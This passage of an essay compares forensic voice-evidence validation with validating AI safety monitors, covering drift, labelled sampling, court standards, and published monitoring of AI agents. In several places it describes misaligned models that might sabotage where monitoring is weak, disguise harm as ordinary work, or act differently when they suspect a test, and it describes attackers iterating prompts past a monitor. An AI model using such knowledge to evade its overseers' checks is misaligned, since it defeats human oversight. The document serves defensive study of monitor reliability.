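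After an alarm, the operator should stop presenting the monitor's likelihood ratios as validated for the current traffic, because they came from data that no longer describe it. It is also worth finding out which product, language or group of customers the new items come from, and sending some of them to be labelled. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the ratios still hold, since concept shift can make every verdict wrong without changing any score.

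### A steady sample of labelled traffic

An operator can use labels to answer questions that no analysis of scores can answer. For example, the operator could draw 100 flagged prompts at random and have people judge whether each is an attack, to find out which row of the Gemini table describes the new traffic. About 50 would be attacks if attacks had become more common, and about 7 if security questions had. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts each week. A random sample of that size would be enough to distinguish 50% from 7%, but not 12% from 7%.

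Missed attacks are much harder to find. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack, the Gemini probe misses 86 attacks per million prompts, and these are among about 992,000 unflagged prompts. A reviewer who read unflagged prompts at random would find about one attack in every 11,500.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a partial solution that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Pinterest samples more heavily from content that its safety models score as risky, but gives every item some chance of selection. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. If it samples 1 in 10 high-risk items and 1 in 1,000 low-risk ones, each violation it finds counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. At a fixed labelling budget, using risk scores increased the share of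 violations in the samples 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by number of views alone.

The estimate's main advantage is that it does not rely on the scores being right. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores worse in a simulation, the estimated share of violations stayed within a relative error of 0.3%. The confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and by 63% under severe. The shift in the scores therefore made the estimate less precise, but did not introduce the hidden bias that it would with a fixed threshold.

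Steering the sample by monitor score helps least with confident misses, which are attacks that the monitor scores near zero. The prompt-injection detectors gave some attacks such scores. These attacks are among the items least likely to be sampled, and when one is sampled, it gets so much weight that the day's estimate jumps. The method remains unbiased over time, but an operator may wait weeks for the first sign of a new kind of attack.

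Pinterest collects 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, which is enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. A language model provides most of the labels, and people check a random subset. If the labelling model were similar to the AI monitor it was checking, both could miss the same attacks and appear to confirm each other, so a developer using this method would have to make sure that the two models did not share the same weaknesses.

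Labelling errors also matter more as harm gets rarer. Suppose 0.1% of items are harmful, and the labeller catches 90% of them but wrongly marks 0.1% of benign items as harmful. The labeller will then mark about 0.19% of all items as harmful, nearly twice the true figure. Careful human labellers make mistakes at such rates too, so apparent violations need a second review before anyone concludes that attacks have doubled.

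Labels that arrive steadily can also drive a better alarm, one that responds to lost calibration rather than to changed inputs. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, keep a running total S of the evidence that a classifier's stated probabilities have become wrong in a particular way, for instance that the true odds are now double the stated ones. For each labelled item,

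S_new = max(0, S_old + ln[ P(label | doubled odds) / P(label | stated odds) ])

Doubling the odds for an item with a stated probability of 0.5 raises its probability to 0.67. If the item turns out to be harmful, S rises by ln(0.67/0.5), or 0.29, and if it is benign, S falls by 0.41 but never below zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit that the method recalculates by simulation at each step. A second total for halved odds would detect errors in the other direction, so this kind of alarm, unlike the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can show whether the stated probabilities are too low or too high.

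In simulations where labels arrived one at a time, the alarm sounded after an average of 37 labels when the true odds had doubled, compared with about 230 when nothing was wrong. Franck and colleagues also tested the alarm on a classifier that distinguished vehicles from animals but had not been trained on birds or aeroplanes. The alarm did not sound during 8,000 familiar images, but it did after 47 of the new ones.

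Monitors of rare harms would need far more labels than that. The simulated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each label was informative. If a monitor gives a typical item a 0.1% probability of harm, doubling the odds raises it only to 0.2%, and nearly every label is "benign" either way. Detecting the change would probably take thousands of labels. Applying the chart to flagged items, where the stated probabilities are higher, would be a better use of reviewers' time, though it would reveal nothing about attacks the monitor missed.

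Priye and colleagues confirmed in experiments that small changes are hard to catch even with labels. They simulated concept shift by turning some of the routing system's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Their alarm had labels for 5% of traffic. When the change affected 2.5% of outcomes, the alarm detected it within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of runs, and by then the system had given many wrong answers.

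Fresh labels could correct for a larger shift, but the system then answered fewer requests. After a 5% change, recalibrating on newly labelled requests brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, with only 51.7% of requests answered, roughly half as many as before. After a 10% change, the system could not certify any answers at all. This is partly because certification requires showing from a finite sample that the error rate is below 10%, which gets much harder as the true rate approaches that limit. In one of Priye and colleagues' calculations, with 50 groups of requests to certify separately, each group needs 450 labelled answers if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

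Labels can reveal concept shift only if they also follow the current definition of harm. If reviewers use last year's guidelines, their labels will agree with a monitor trained on those guidelines, and the sample won't reveal the shift. Pinterest records which policy version was used for each label and periodically relabels older items so that figures from different periods remain comparable. A monitor's developer would need to do the same after every policy change, because otherwise a rise in measured harm could be due entirely to a stricter rule.

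## What must be shown before a verdict may be relied on?

Fresh labels can show how well a monitor is doing on current traffic, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough to act on its verdicts. Forensic voice researchers faced the same question once they had agreed on how to test their systems. A practitioner could describe a system's performance with a Cllr value and a Tippett plot and still not know whether to take its output to court. In September 2019, 12 specialists met for two days to work out a common answer. After five rounds of written comments, Morrison and colleagues published a consensus statement in 2021, with 13 authors and 7 further supporters.

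### The 2021 procedure

The statement applies to systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios from relevant data, quantitative measurements and statistical models. It covers evidence for court but not investigative uses. For each case, it recommends that the practitioner take these steps.

1. State the two propositions, including the relevant population, and describe the conditions of both recordings.
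2. Find calibration and validation data that represent that population and reflect those conditions. In each validation pair, one recording should match the conditions of the questioned recording and the other those of the known recording.
3. Keep the two sets of data apart, so that nobody whose voice helped to train or calibrate the system appears in the validation data.
4. Run the system on the validation pairs without giving it the answers. Report Cllr and a Tippett plot, and look for signs of miscalibration in both.
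5. Compare the recordings in the case, and check whether the validation results support the likelihood ratio.

A practitioner with few speakers can satisfy step 3 by cross-validation. For each pair of speakers A and B, the practitioner fits the calibration line to every score that involves neither A nor B, then uses that line to calibrate the score from comparing A with B.

Step 5 checks for mistakes. If the validation ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case recordings gave a ratio of 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would be suspicious, because the data may not represent the speaker's population or the recording conditions. They would accept a value just beyond the range.

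Whether the data in step 2 are good enough is a subjective judgement. The practitioner should tell the court this and explain the basis for the judgement, including any research on how mismatch affects the system and any measurements of it, such as differences in background noise or duration. A second expert can then examine the description of the data and disagree. Morrison and colleagues argue that judgements this early in the process are less open to bias than a direct judgement about whether two voices match. That seems right, but a practitioner who knows which answer the police want could still choose data that favour it, so disclosure matters.

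Practitioners should end the evaluation without running the comparison if they can't find or produce a validation report for sufficiently similar conditions, or if the validation results are not well calibrated. Adding a calibration model may fix poor calibration. Stopping before the comparison avoids producing a number that someone might later be tempted to use.

### Why the only pass mark is 1

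The consensus accepts any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1, even if it is not very accurate. A system that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of exactly 1. Noisy ten-second recordings will produce ratios close to 1 and a high Cllr, but if the system is calibrated, those ratios correctly show how weak the evidence is. Rejecting the evidence because it is weak would be a version of the defence attorney's fallacy.

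The pass mark is very easy to reach. For example, a calibrated system that outputs 1.5 for 60% of same-speaker pairs and 40% of different-speaker pairs, and 1/1.5 for all the rest, passes with a Cllr of 0.97. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from requiring good calibration, which Cllr alone can't establish.

A Cllr below 1 is also not enough for a monitor, because its ratios may still be too small to change any decision. A forensic practitioner can leave the court to decide whether a ratio is large enough, and the court can combine a ratio of 1.5 with witnesses and other evidence. But suppose an operator has only the monitor's output and needs a ratio of 10 to justify a human review. If the ratios never exceed 1.5, the operator will review nothing, and the money spent running the monitor will be wasted. A developer should therefore also ask whether the ratios are ever large enough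 to change a decision, given the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error.

### What courts ask of an expert's method

American courts have two main tests for scientific evidence. Under *Frye*, a 1923 decision that some states still follow, a method must have gained general acceptance in the relevant scientific community. In 1993, the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision made general acceptance one of several factors a judge considers, along with whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether standards control its use.

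Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Many courts had left them for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

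Morrison and colleagues wrote their statement to describe what their scientific community generally accepts, and general acceptance is the *Frye* criterion. A sceptical judge could ask who belongs to that community, because the organisers chose people with experience of validation, while most of the police agencies in the INTERPOL survey did not use likelihood ratios. The statement fits *Daubert* better, because a validation under the conditions of the case gives the judge a measure of performance to consider. The lack of reliable error rates counted against the spectrograms in *Angleton*.

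In England and Wales, practice directions list factors that a court may consider in assessing an expert's reliability. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, quote one that covers the extent and quality of the expert's data and the validity of the methods behind them. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, also requires practitioners to demonstrate that a method does what they claim. The code covers many disciplines, so voice experts must work out what such a demonstration should involve. The interpretation and reporting parts of ISO 21043, the international forensic standard, were published in 2025. They provide a common framework for weighing how far evidence supports one proposition over another, but set no minimum performance for a voice system.

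### Two attempts in 2015

Lawyers tried to introduce automatic voice comparison in an American and an English court in 2015, and neither attempt produced a general ruling. In the American case, *Ahmed*, a New York terrorism prosecution, the prosecution's expert had combined an automatic system with listening and acoustic measurements. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) reports that the judge held an extensive *Daubert* hearing, but that a plea deal ended the case before any ruling.

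In *Slade*, the English Court of Appeal rejected the analysis. Kirchhübel and colleagues later noted in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* that the court did not decide whether such evidence could ever be admissible.

Investigators have long used methods they wouldn't present in court. The FBI stopped presenting spectrograms as evidence after a 1979 report by the National Research Council, but an FBI scientist told Morrison and Thompson that the bureau kept using them in investigations until 2011. It then switched to automatic systems, again only for investigations. A false lead does limited harm if someone checks it before acting.

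### The stalled American rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to AI output when an expert relies on it, but a witness with no expertise might just repeat the output. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No American evidence rule squarely forbids this. A monitor's verdict could reach a jury in the same way if an employee who knew nothing about the monitor testified that it had flagged the defendant's account.

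Proposed federal Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May 2026 not to recommend the rule for the time being. As of December 2026, the rule is not in force and seems unlikely to be soon.

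Furman (2026), the committee's chair, describes the objections in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. A few thought there was no problem yet for a rule to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI output was already reaching criminal courts without expert testimony. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system, or whether unbiased validation tests could instead show that it was reliable.

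The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so it would probably cover monitors.

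In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Bellin's abstract treats Rule 707 as having failed at the comment stage.

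Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman reports that the committee considers hearsay a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. For a monitor's verdict, the Rule 707 approach looks more useful, since the judge would directly ask how well the monitor works on items like the one in dispute.

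### Does the procedure suit human experts?

Many practitioners use no automatic system. They listen repeatedly to both recordings, measure features such as pitch and vowel sounds, and form an overall opinion. The analyst decides which features to examine, which passages to measure and how unusual a similarity is. Kirchhübel and colleagues argue that the method therefore can't be separated from the person using it, and that validation should consist of testing the analyst's competence.

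They also consider the consensus procedure impossible for such work. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, they imagine a validation with 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker comparisons. Each comparison would take ten hours or more, so the validation would take at least 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, and the analyst would have to repeat it for a sufficiently different type of case. When they wrote their first article, the British field consisted of about five sole practitioners and one company with four analysts.

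Morrison's 2023 reply, *A single test pair does not a method validation make*, suggested that a practical validation set might include recordings from between the upper tens and lower hundreds of speakers, and that practitioners should switch to automatic systems. Kirchhübel and colleagues answered that he had mistaken one example for their whole proposal, a portfolio of varied tests accumulated over a career. They also pointed out that many case recordings are too poor for an automatic system. The small share of German police cases that qualified for automatic analysis supports this point.

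The 2,000 hours show that thorough testing takes a long time, but not that less testing is enough. An analyst who makes no mistakes in 10 different-speaker comparisons could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 comparisons without a mistake, the limit falls to 3%. A portfolio of tests becomes more useful as it grows, but if each test covers a different accent and type of recording, only a handful may be relevant to any one case. A court could reasonably admit such an expert, but it should know how few relevant tests there were.

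### Applying the procedure to a monitor

Monitors are much easier to test than human analysts, because a developer can run thousands of labelled items through a monitor in minutes. No source shows a developer following the consensus procedure, so what follows is an argument about how it could work.

The developer would first write down the propositions, for example "this transcript contains an attempt to disable logging" and "this transcript comes from ordinary work by the same coding agent". The validation set would then need transcripts of both kinds from that agent, with similar lengths, languages and tools.

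A random split is not enough to keep training and test data apart. The nearest equivalent of a speaker is whatever makes a group of items resemble each other, such as the red-teamer who wrote them, the template they share or the language model that generated them. If one red-teamer wrote 100 variations of an attack and 80 went into training, the other 20 would be an easy test, so the developer should hold out everything by that red-teamer. Someone must also remove file names, account labels and other traces that would reveal to the monitor which transcripts are tests.

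The range check needs adjusting for volume. Suppose the highest ratio among 10,000 benign validation items is 300. If a monitor then reads a million benign items a day from the same distribution, about 100 of them will exceed 300 by chance. Several thousand a day would suggest that the validation data no longer represent the traffic, but a single item above the range would not.

The stopping rules also need a different form, because switching off an unvalidated monitor would leave the traffic unmonitored. Since the consensus does not cover investigative uses, a developer could keep using the monitor to produce leads for people to check, but stop attaching a likelihood ratio to them. Banning a customer, telling the police or announcing that a model attempted sabotage is closer to presenting evidence in court. Nobody should base such a decision on a verdict reached under conditions for which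 the developer has not validated the monitor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In 2026, GovAI assessed what companies disclose about the offline monitoring of their internal AI agents. It knew of only two companies that had published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's monitoring was overall.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic does not report how many of the synthetic attacks reach a reviewer. The share flagged could be far higher than the share read. If Anthropic's reviewers chose their roughly 50 transcripts a week at random from the 100,000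 flagged by its systems, each would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read. The actual selection is presumably much better than random, but the flag rate does not measure how much better.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose employees notice only the 10 most blatant of 100 incidents. A monitor that catches only those 10 would flag every transcript that employees flagged, yet detect just 10% of incidents.

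GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of reviewed attacks that people escalate. It also recommends reporting the time between an attack and its detection, and using synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. The invented figures below show why the three shares matter.

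| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the transcript | 80% | 80% |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 72% |
| Later filters send it to a person | 25% | 18% |
| The reviewer escalates it | 70% | 13% |

A company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, even though people would respond to only 13% of attacks. Even 13% might be an overestimate, because a misaligned model that could detect where monitoring was weak might attack there. Separate figures for each type of deployment would help outsiders see these weak spots.

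The third recommendation amounts to a competency test for the reviewers. Testing them raises the same problem as testing human voice analysts, because their judgement is part of the method and each test takes up their time. A company could mix synthetic attacks into the review queue without telling reviewers which they are. At 50 transcripts a week, adding five synthetic ones would increase the workload by a tenth and provide 260 tests a year.

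The five recommendations would show how likely the pipeline is to catch an attack, which is what someone worried about sabotage needs to know. But none of them concerns harmless transcripts, so they would not show how strongly a flag indicates an attack. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900 when the false-positive rate is 0.1%, but only 3 when it is 30%. Outsiders would also need false-positive rates for the same types of deployment. Forensic validation always includes both detection and false-positive rates.

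### Harmful examples that resemble real ones

GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, and the second and third depend on it. A forensic laboratory that simulates a telephone line can compare the simulation with real calls, but a developer who invents a sabotage attempt by a misaligned model may have no real attempt to compare it with. GovAI therefore asks for similarity to "hypothetical real attacks", but nobody can measure that similarity.

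Synthetic attacks might be too easy to detect. The person or language model writing them has to include clearly harmful behaviour, or the label would be doubtful. A capable model that wanted to avoid detection would try to make its behaviour look like ordinary work. Synthetic attacks can also be unrealistic in ways unrelated to harm, such as very tidy file names or a task that ends too neatly, and the monitor may respond to these details.

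A developer can at least test for the second problem by generating harmless transcripts with the same process used for the synthetic attacks. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks and 1% of real harmless transcripts, for an apparent likelihood ratio of 90. If it also flags 30% of the synthetic harmless transcripts, the likelihood ratio among synthetic transcripts is only 3. Much of the apparent strength came from telling synthetic transcripts from real ones. Failing this test would show that the detection rate can't be taken at face value, though the attacks could still be unrealistic if the monitor passed.

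Instead of writing the attacks themselves, developers can put a model in a situation that tempts it to misbehave and record what it does. The transcripts then come from a real model. However, tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 suggest that new models often suspect they are being evaluated, and they may behave differently when they do. The recorded misbehavior might therefore come disproportionately from cases in which the model did not notice the test or did not care, and it may be easier to detect than careful sabotage.

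Real incidents are better evidence than synthetic attacks, but there are few of them, and most are ones that someone has already detected. Developers could use them to check that synthetic attacks are no easier to catch than known real ones. If a monitor catches 95% of synthetic attacks but only 12 of 20 real incidents, the synthetic set is too easy. Even if it catches all 20, undetected incidents could still be much harder to catch.

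The forensic rule about disclosure is therefore especially important here. A developer would have to state that the match between synthetic and real attacks is a judgement, give the reasons for it and describe the synthetic attacks well enough for someone else to dispute that judgement. Publishing detailed attacks could help people evade the monitor, so the developer might show them only to an outside assessor who agrees to keep them confidential.

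### Where the comparison with courts fails

A court weighs voice evidence one piece at a time, and opposing lawyers have an incentive to challenge it, but no one challenges each of the millions of verdicts a monitor produces. If a monitor's developer chooses unsuitable data for a type of item, the mistake affects every item of that type until someone notices, whereas the same mistake by a forensic practitioner affects one case.

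Attackers can also learn from a monitor's decisions. Suppose validation shows that a monitor catches 99% of attacks, and an attacker tries 100 variations of one request. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. In practice they would not be independent, and an attacker who learned from each refusal might do better still. Validation on single prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor resists a persistent attacker. A developer would have to test that by letting red-teamers make repeated attempts.

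A validation report can become outdated when the monitored model is updated. A monitor's developer can keep the old version of the monitor until the new one has been tested, as a laboratory can with its software, but the monitored model may still change, which can multiply a probe's false-positive rate. Rerunning a probe on the same labelled prompts takes little effort. Agent transcripts are harder to reuse because a new model would carry out the tasks differently, so the developer may need to generate and label them again.

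A classifier that checks a reply as the model writes it has to let the text through or stop it, so withholding a verdict still leads to one of those results. A court, by contrast, can postpone a hearing for months while an expert collects recordings, and a practitioner can decline to give an opinion. The developer must therefore choose the classifier's default in advance for each kind of harm, perhaps blocking uncertain requests about biological weapons and allowing uncertain requests about ordinary software security.

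A monitor's score matters less than a likelihood ratio does in a voice case, because people can often read the flagged item themselves. A reviewer doesn't need a ratio to recognize a planned attack that a user has described in plain words. The score matters more when the harm is hard to see even on careful reading, such as a subtle flaw that an agent may have put into a program on purpose.

### Validation in advance or case by case

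Morrison and colleagues allow practitioners to validate a system in advance, under conditions they expect in future cases. When a case arrives, practitioners judge whether an existing validation report is similar enough to use. If no single report is similar enough, they may estimate the system's performance from several reports and explain the estimate. Otherwise they must collect new data and validate the system for that case, or stop.

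Routine monitoring leaves no time to validate each verdict as it arrives, so developers have to validate the monitor in advance. The number of traffic types to test grows quickly. Five languages, four products and three ranges of length make 60 types, and 50 harmful examples of each would require 3,000. A developer would probably start with the most common types and those where a mistake would do the most harm.

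Estimating performance for the remaining types is risky. Tests on short prompts alone would not have shown that the simplest Gemini probe would miss almost every attack in very long prompts. Estimating between two tested lengths is safer but still carries some risk, since *The Oversight Gap* found that no individual monitor's performance declined smoothly as agent sessions got longer.

Case-by-case validation makes sense for the few verdicts with serious consequences. Suppose a monitor flags a Portuguese conversation as a credible threat, and the company is considering a report to the police. Staff could collect known threats and harmless Portuguese fiction about violence, and find out within days how well the monitor distinguishes them. If the danger seemed imminent, they would have to act on their own reading of the conversation instead.

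A validation designed after a flag is more open to bias than one completed in advance, because the staff already know the monitor's verdict and can choose examples that make it look sound. They could reduce this risk by having someone who has not seen the score select the data, and by recording the selection before anyone calculates the new likelihood ratio.

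## How should a report state strength and doubt?

Someone who receives a monitor's verdict needs to know how strongly the evidence points to harm and how far to trust that estimate. Most forensic statisticians would express the strength as a likelihood ratio, but they disagree about how to express doubt about the ratio. Experiments suggest that lay people misjudge likelihood ratios in every format researchers have tried. The dispute and the experiments concern evidence in court, so they apply to monitors only by analogy.

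### One number or a range?

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, and its developer thinks its false-positive rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then either 900 or 100, and the developer could report that range. Alternatively, the developer could average the two false-positive rates. Given what the developer knows, the monitor has a 0.5% chance of flagging a benign item, so the ratio is 90/0.5, or 180.

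Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe both positions. Some Bayesians think it makes no sense to put an interval around the ratio of 180, because the calculation already accounts for the uncertainty. A single number is also easier to act on. If an operator needs a ratio of 300 to justify some action, 180 is too low, but a range from 100 to 900 leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of 300.

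Others want an interval because a ratio depends on limited samples, imperfect measurements and the choice of model. The ratio of 180, for example, assumes the two rates are equally probable. Someone who thought the lower rate nine times as probable as the higher one would get 500, and a reader who saw only one of these numbers would not know that the choice of probabilities mattered.

Lund and Iyer's own objection goes deeper. They argue that a likelihood ratio belongs to whoever computes it. Under Bayes' theorem, jurors should multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. If they use the expert's ratio instead, the calculation becomes

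posterior odds (juror) = prior odds (juror) × likelihood ratio (expert)

Bayesian decision theory doesn't support this mixture, because it describes how one person's beliefs should fit together.

A ratio can also depend on prior probabilities that are easy to overlook. The Gemini probe's ratio of 131, for example, falls to about 70 if a tenth of benign prompts are security questions. An operator whose customers ask more security questions therefore needs a different ratio from the developer's.

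The choice of statistical model matters most at extreme scores. Lund and Iyer used software to compare 10,000 pairs of simulated fingerprints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. No different-finger pair scored above 36. They then calculated the likelihood ratio under many pairs of score distributions consistent with the data. For scores of 37 and 38, the ratio had a lower limit but no upper one, because it was consistent with the data that different fingers never score that high. A monitor's highest scores raise the same problem, and one response is to cap the ratio.

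Lund and Iyer propose that experts explore such choices systematically. An expert would calculate the range of ratios under strict assumptions, such as normally distributed measurements, and then under progressively looser ones. They call the widening ranges an "uncertainty pyramid". A presentation on the U.S. Department of Justice website lists seven choices that can affect a ratio, including the relevant population, the model and the reference database. In an article about the 2017 paper, NIST gives the example of two experts who both reason correctly and arrive at ratios of 50 and 500. (NIST itself takes no position on how courts should receive evidence.)

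Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the objection a straw man. They write that nobody expects jurors to adopt an expert's ratio without question; jurors hear the expert explain it under cross-examination and can then accept, reject or adapt it. They also deny that there is a "true" ratio that the expert's could deviate from, because a probability describes someone's state of knowledge. They consider sensitivity analysis good practice, but say that experts already explore their assumptions in testimony and that the choice of model often explains only a small part of the variation.

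In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) used quotations to answer the charge that they had attacked a straw man. For example, Robertson and Vignaux suggested in 1992 that an expert in a paternity case tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". That sounds like advising the court to use the expert's ratio, so the charge seems unfair. But both sides now agree that recipients should judge the ratio for themselves.

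The objection applies more strongly to monitors than to courts. Software that blocks a reply whenever the ratio exceeds a threshold can't check the developer's assumptions, so it does what Lund and Iyer warn against. A reasonable compromise would be to report one number, which a threshold requires, and list beside it the values that other defensible choices would give. An interval that covered only sampling error would omit the effect of choosing a different benign population, which can change the Gemini probe's ratio from 131 to 14.

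### Letting recipients work out their own ratio

If recipients should form their own ratio, they need something to base it on. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, propose that they use the expert's test results. They imagine a layperson, Alice, who hears a fingerprint examiner, Bert, declare an "identification". Alice treats Bert's statement as a piece of evidence and asks how often he would make it in each case:

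Alice's ratio = P(Bert says "identification" | same finger) / P(Bert says "identification" | different fingers)

At first she assumes only that Bert has some ability to tell fingers apart. Averaging over all the rates consistent with that assumption gives probabilities of 8/15 and 2/15, so her ratio is 4. Bert then shows her these results from a large study of examiners:

| Prints compared | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
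|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 |
| Different fingers | 6 | 455 | 3,622 |

Alice's ratio rises to 358. The rates in the table give a ratio of 418, but six false identifications are too few to estimate their rate precisely, so her initial doubt still affects her ratio. A larger study with the same proportions would bring her ratio closer to 418. Adding one imaginary comparison to each cell of the table gives almost the same answer as her full calculation.

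Alice can treat a numerical ratio the same way. If Bert states a ratio of a billion but gives no test results, her own ratio is only about 2. The exact figure means little because it depends on assumptions that Lund and Iyer call placeholders, but the example illustrates their main point that a very large number from an untested method may deserve very little weight.

The method also works for intervals. Berger and Slooten wrote that they saw no rational way to update odds with an interval. Lund and Iyer answer that Alice would ask how often Bert reports such an interval under each proposition. But they don't recommend intervals, because simpler statements are easier to weigh.

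Test results can also show that a neutral-sounding statement is strong evidence. In a study that Lund and Iyer cite, firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons of cartridge cases from the same gun, and in 735 of 2,180 from different guns. The likelihood ratio of "inconclusive" was therefore about 1/33, which is considerable evidence that the guns were different. A monitor's abstentions may be evidence too. If it abstained on 5% of attacks and 1% of benign items, an abstention would have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of an attack. Developers should therefore count abstentions separately for harmful and benign items when they validate a monitor.

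Lund and Iyer accept that few recipients would do these calculations, but a review tool could do them automatically. A harder problem is that Alice assumes the study represents Bert's work in this case. For a monitor, the most important question is often whether the validation data resemble the flagged item, and a recipient without technical knowledge may have to rely on the developer's answer.

### Numbers, words and labels

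Many forensic organisations recommend expressing likelihood ratios in words, either alone or with a number. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on European guidelines. The last column of the table below adds the probability of harm if 1 item in 10,000 is harmful.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one proposition over the other | Probability of harm |
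|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | none | up to 0.02% |
| 2 to 10 | weak | 0.02% to 0.1% |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | 0.1% to 1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | 1% to 9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | 9% to 50% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong | 50% to 99% |
| over 1,000,000 | extremely strong | over 99% |

The words have no fixed meaning apart from the table, and other scales draw the lines elsewhere. Ratios of 110 and 990 get the same description, while 990 and 1,010 get different ones. A reader who wants to update prior odds needs the ratio itself, because a phrase like "moderately strong" can't be multiplied. When the harm is rare, an item with "strong support" for being an attack can still be harmless more than half the time, which a reviewer probably won't expect from the words.

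An error rate, like a flag, doesn't show how far an item's score was above the threshold. Morrison and colleagues consider error rates unsuitable for assessing systems that output likelihood ratios. A categorical label such as "attack" also includes someone's decision about how much evidence is enough. Automatic blocking requires that decision, but a report to a person doesn't.

Morrison and colleagues favour numerical ratios, with words at most as an addition. This seems sensible for monitors, but the argument for it is mainly logical, and the evidence about what readers understand is less clear.

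### What lay readers understand

The 2025 review by Morrison and colleagues covers 17 papers on how people interpret likelihood ratios. In many of the experiments, researchers asked participants for the odds of guilt before and after they read or heard the forensic evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives an "effective" likelihood ratio. For example, a participant who moves from odds of 1 to odds of 5 has an effective ratio of 5, whatever number the expert gave.

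Effective ratios were nearly always much closer to 1 than stated ratios. When experts stated a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. One experiment presented evidence with a strength of 100 as a ratio, as a 1 in 100 chance of a random match, and in words. The median effective ratio was below 10 in all three formats.

People also had trouble telling large ratios apart. Perkins, a science writer, describes an experiment in which Kristy Martire and colleagues gave mock jurors reports about a shoe mark. Each report gave a ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000, or used a matching phrase. Participants found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating. In another experiment from the review, participants responded similarly to ratios of 5 and 55. They responded more strongly to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but similarly to all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people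 may just sort ratios into small and large, with the boundary between 100 and 450.

Verbal descriptions can make readers treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In the shoe-mark experiment, a ratio of 4.5 made participants think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should. But when the report described the same evidence as "weak or limited" support for guilt, over half of them thought the defendant *less* likely to be guilty. Researchers call this the weak-evidence effect. A later experiment found it in 64% of participants who saw only the words, 32% of those who also saw the whole verbal scale, 38% of those who saw a mark on a line, and 13% of those who saw a number.

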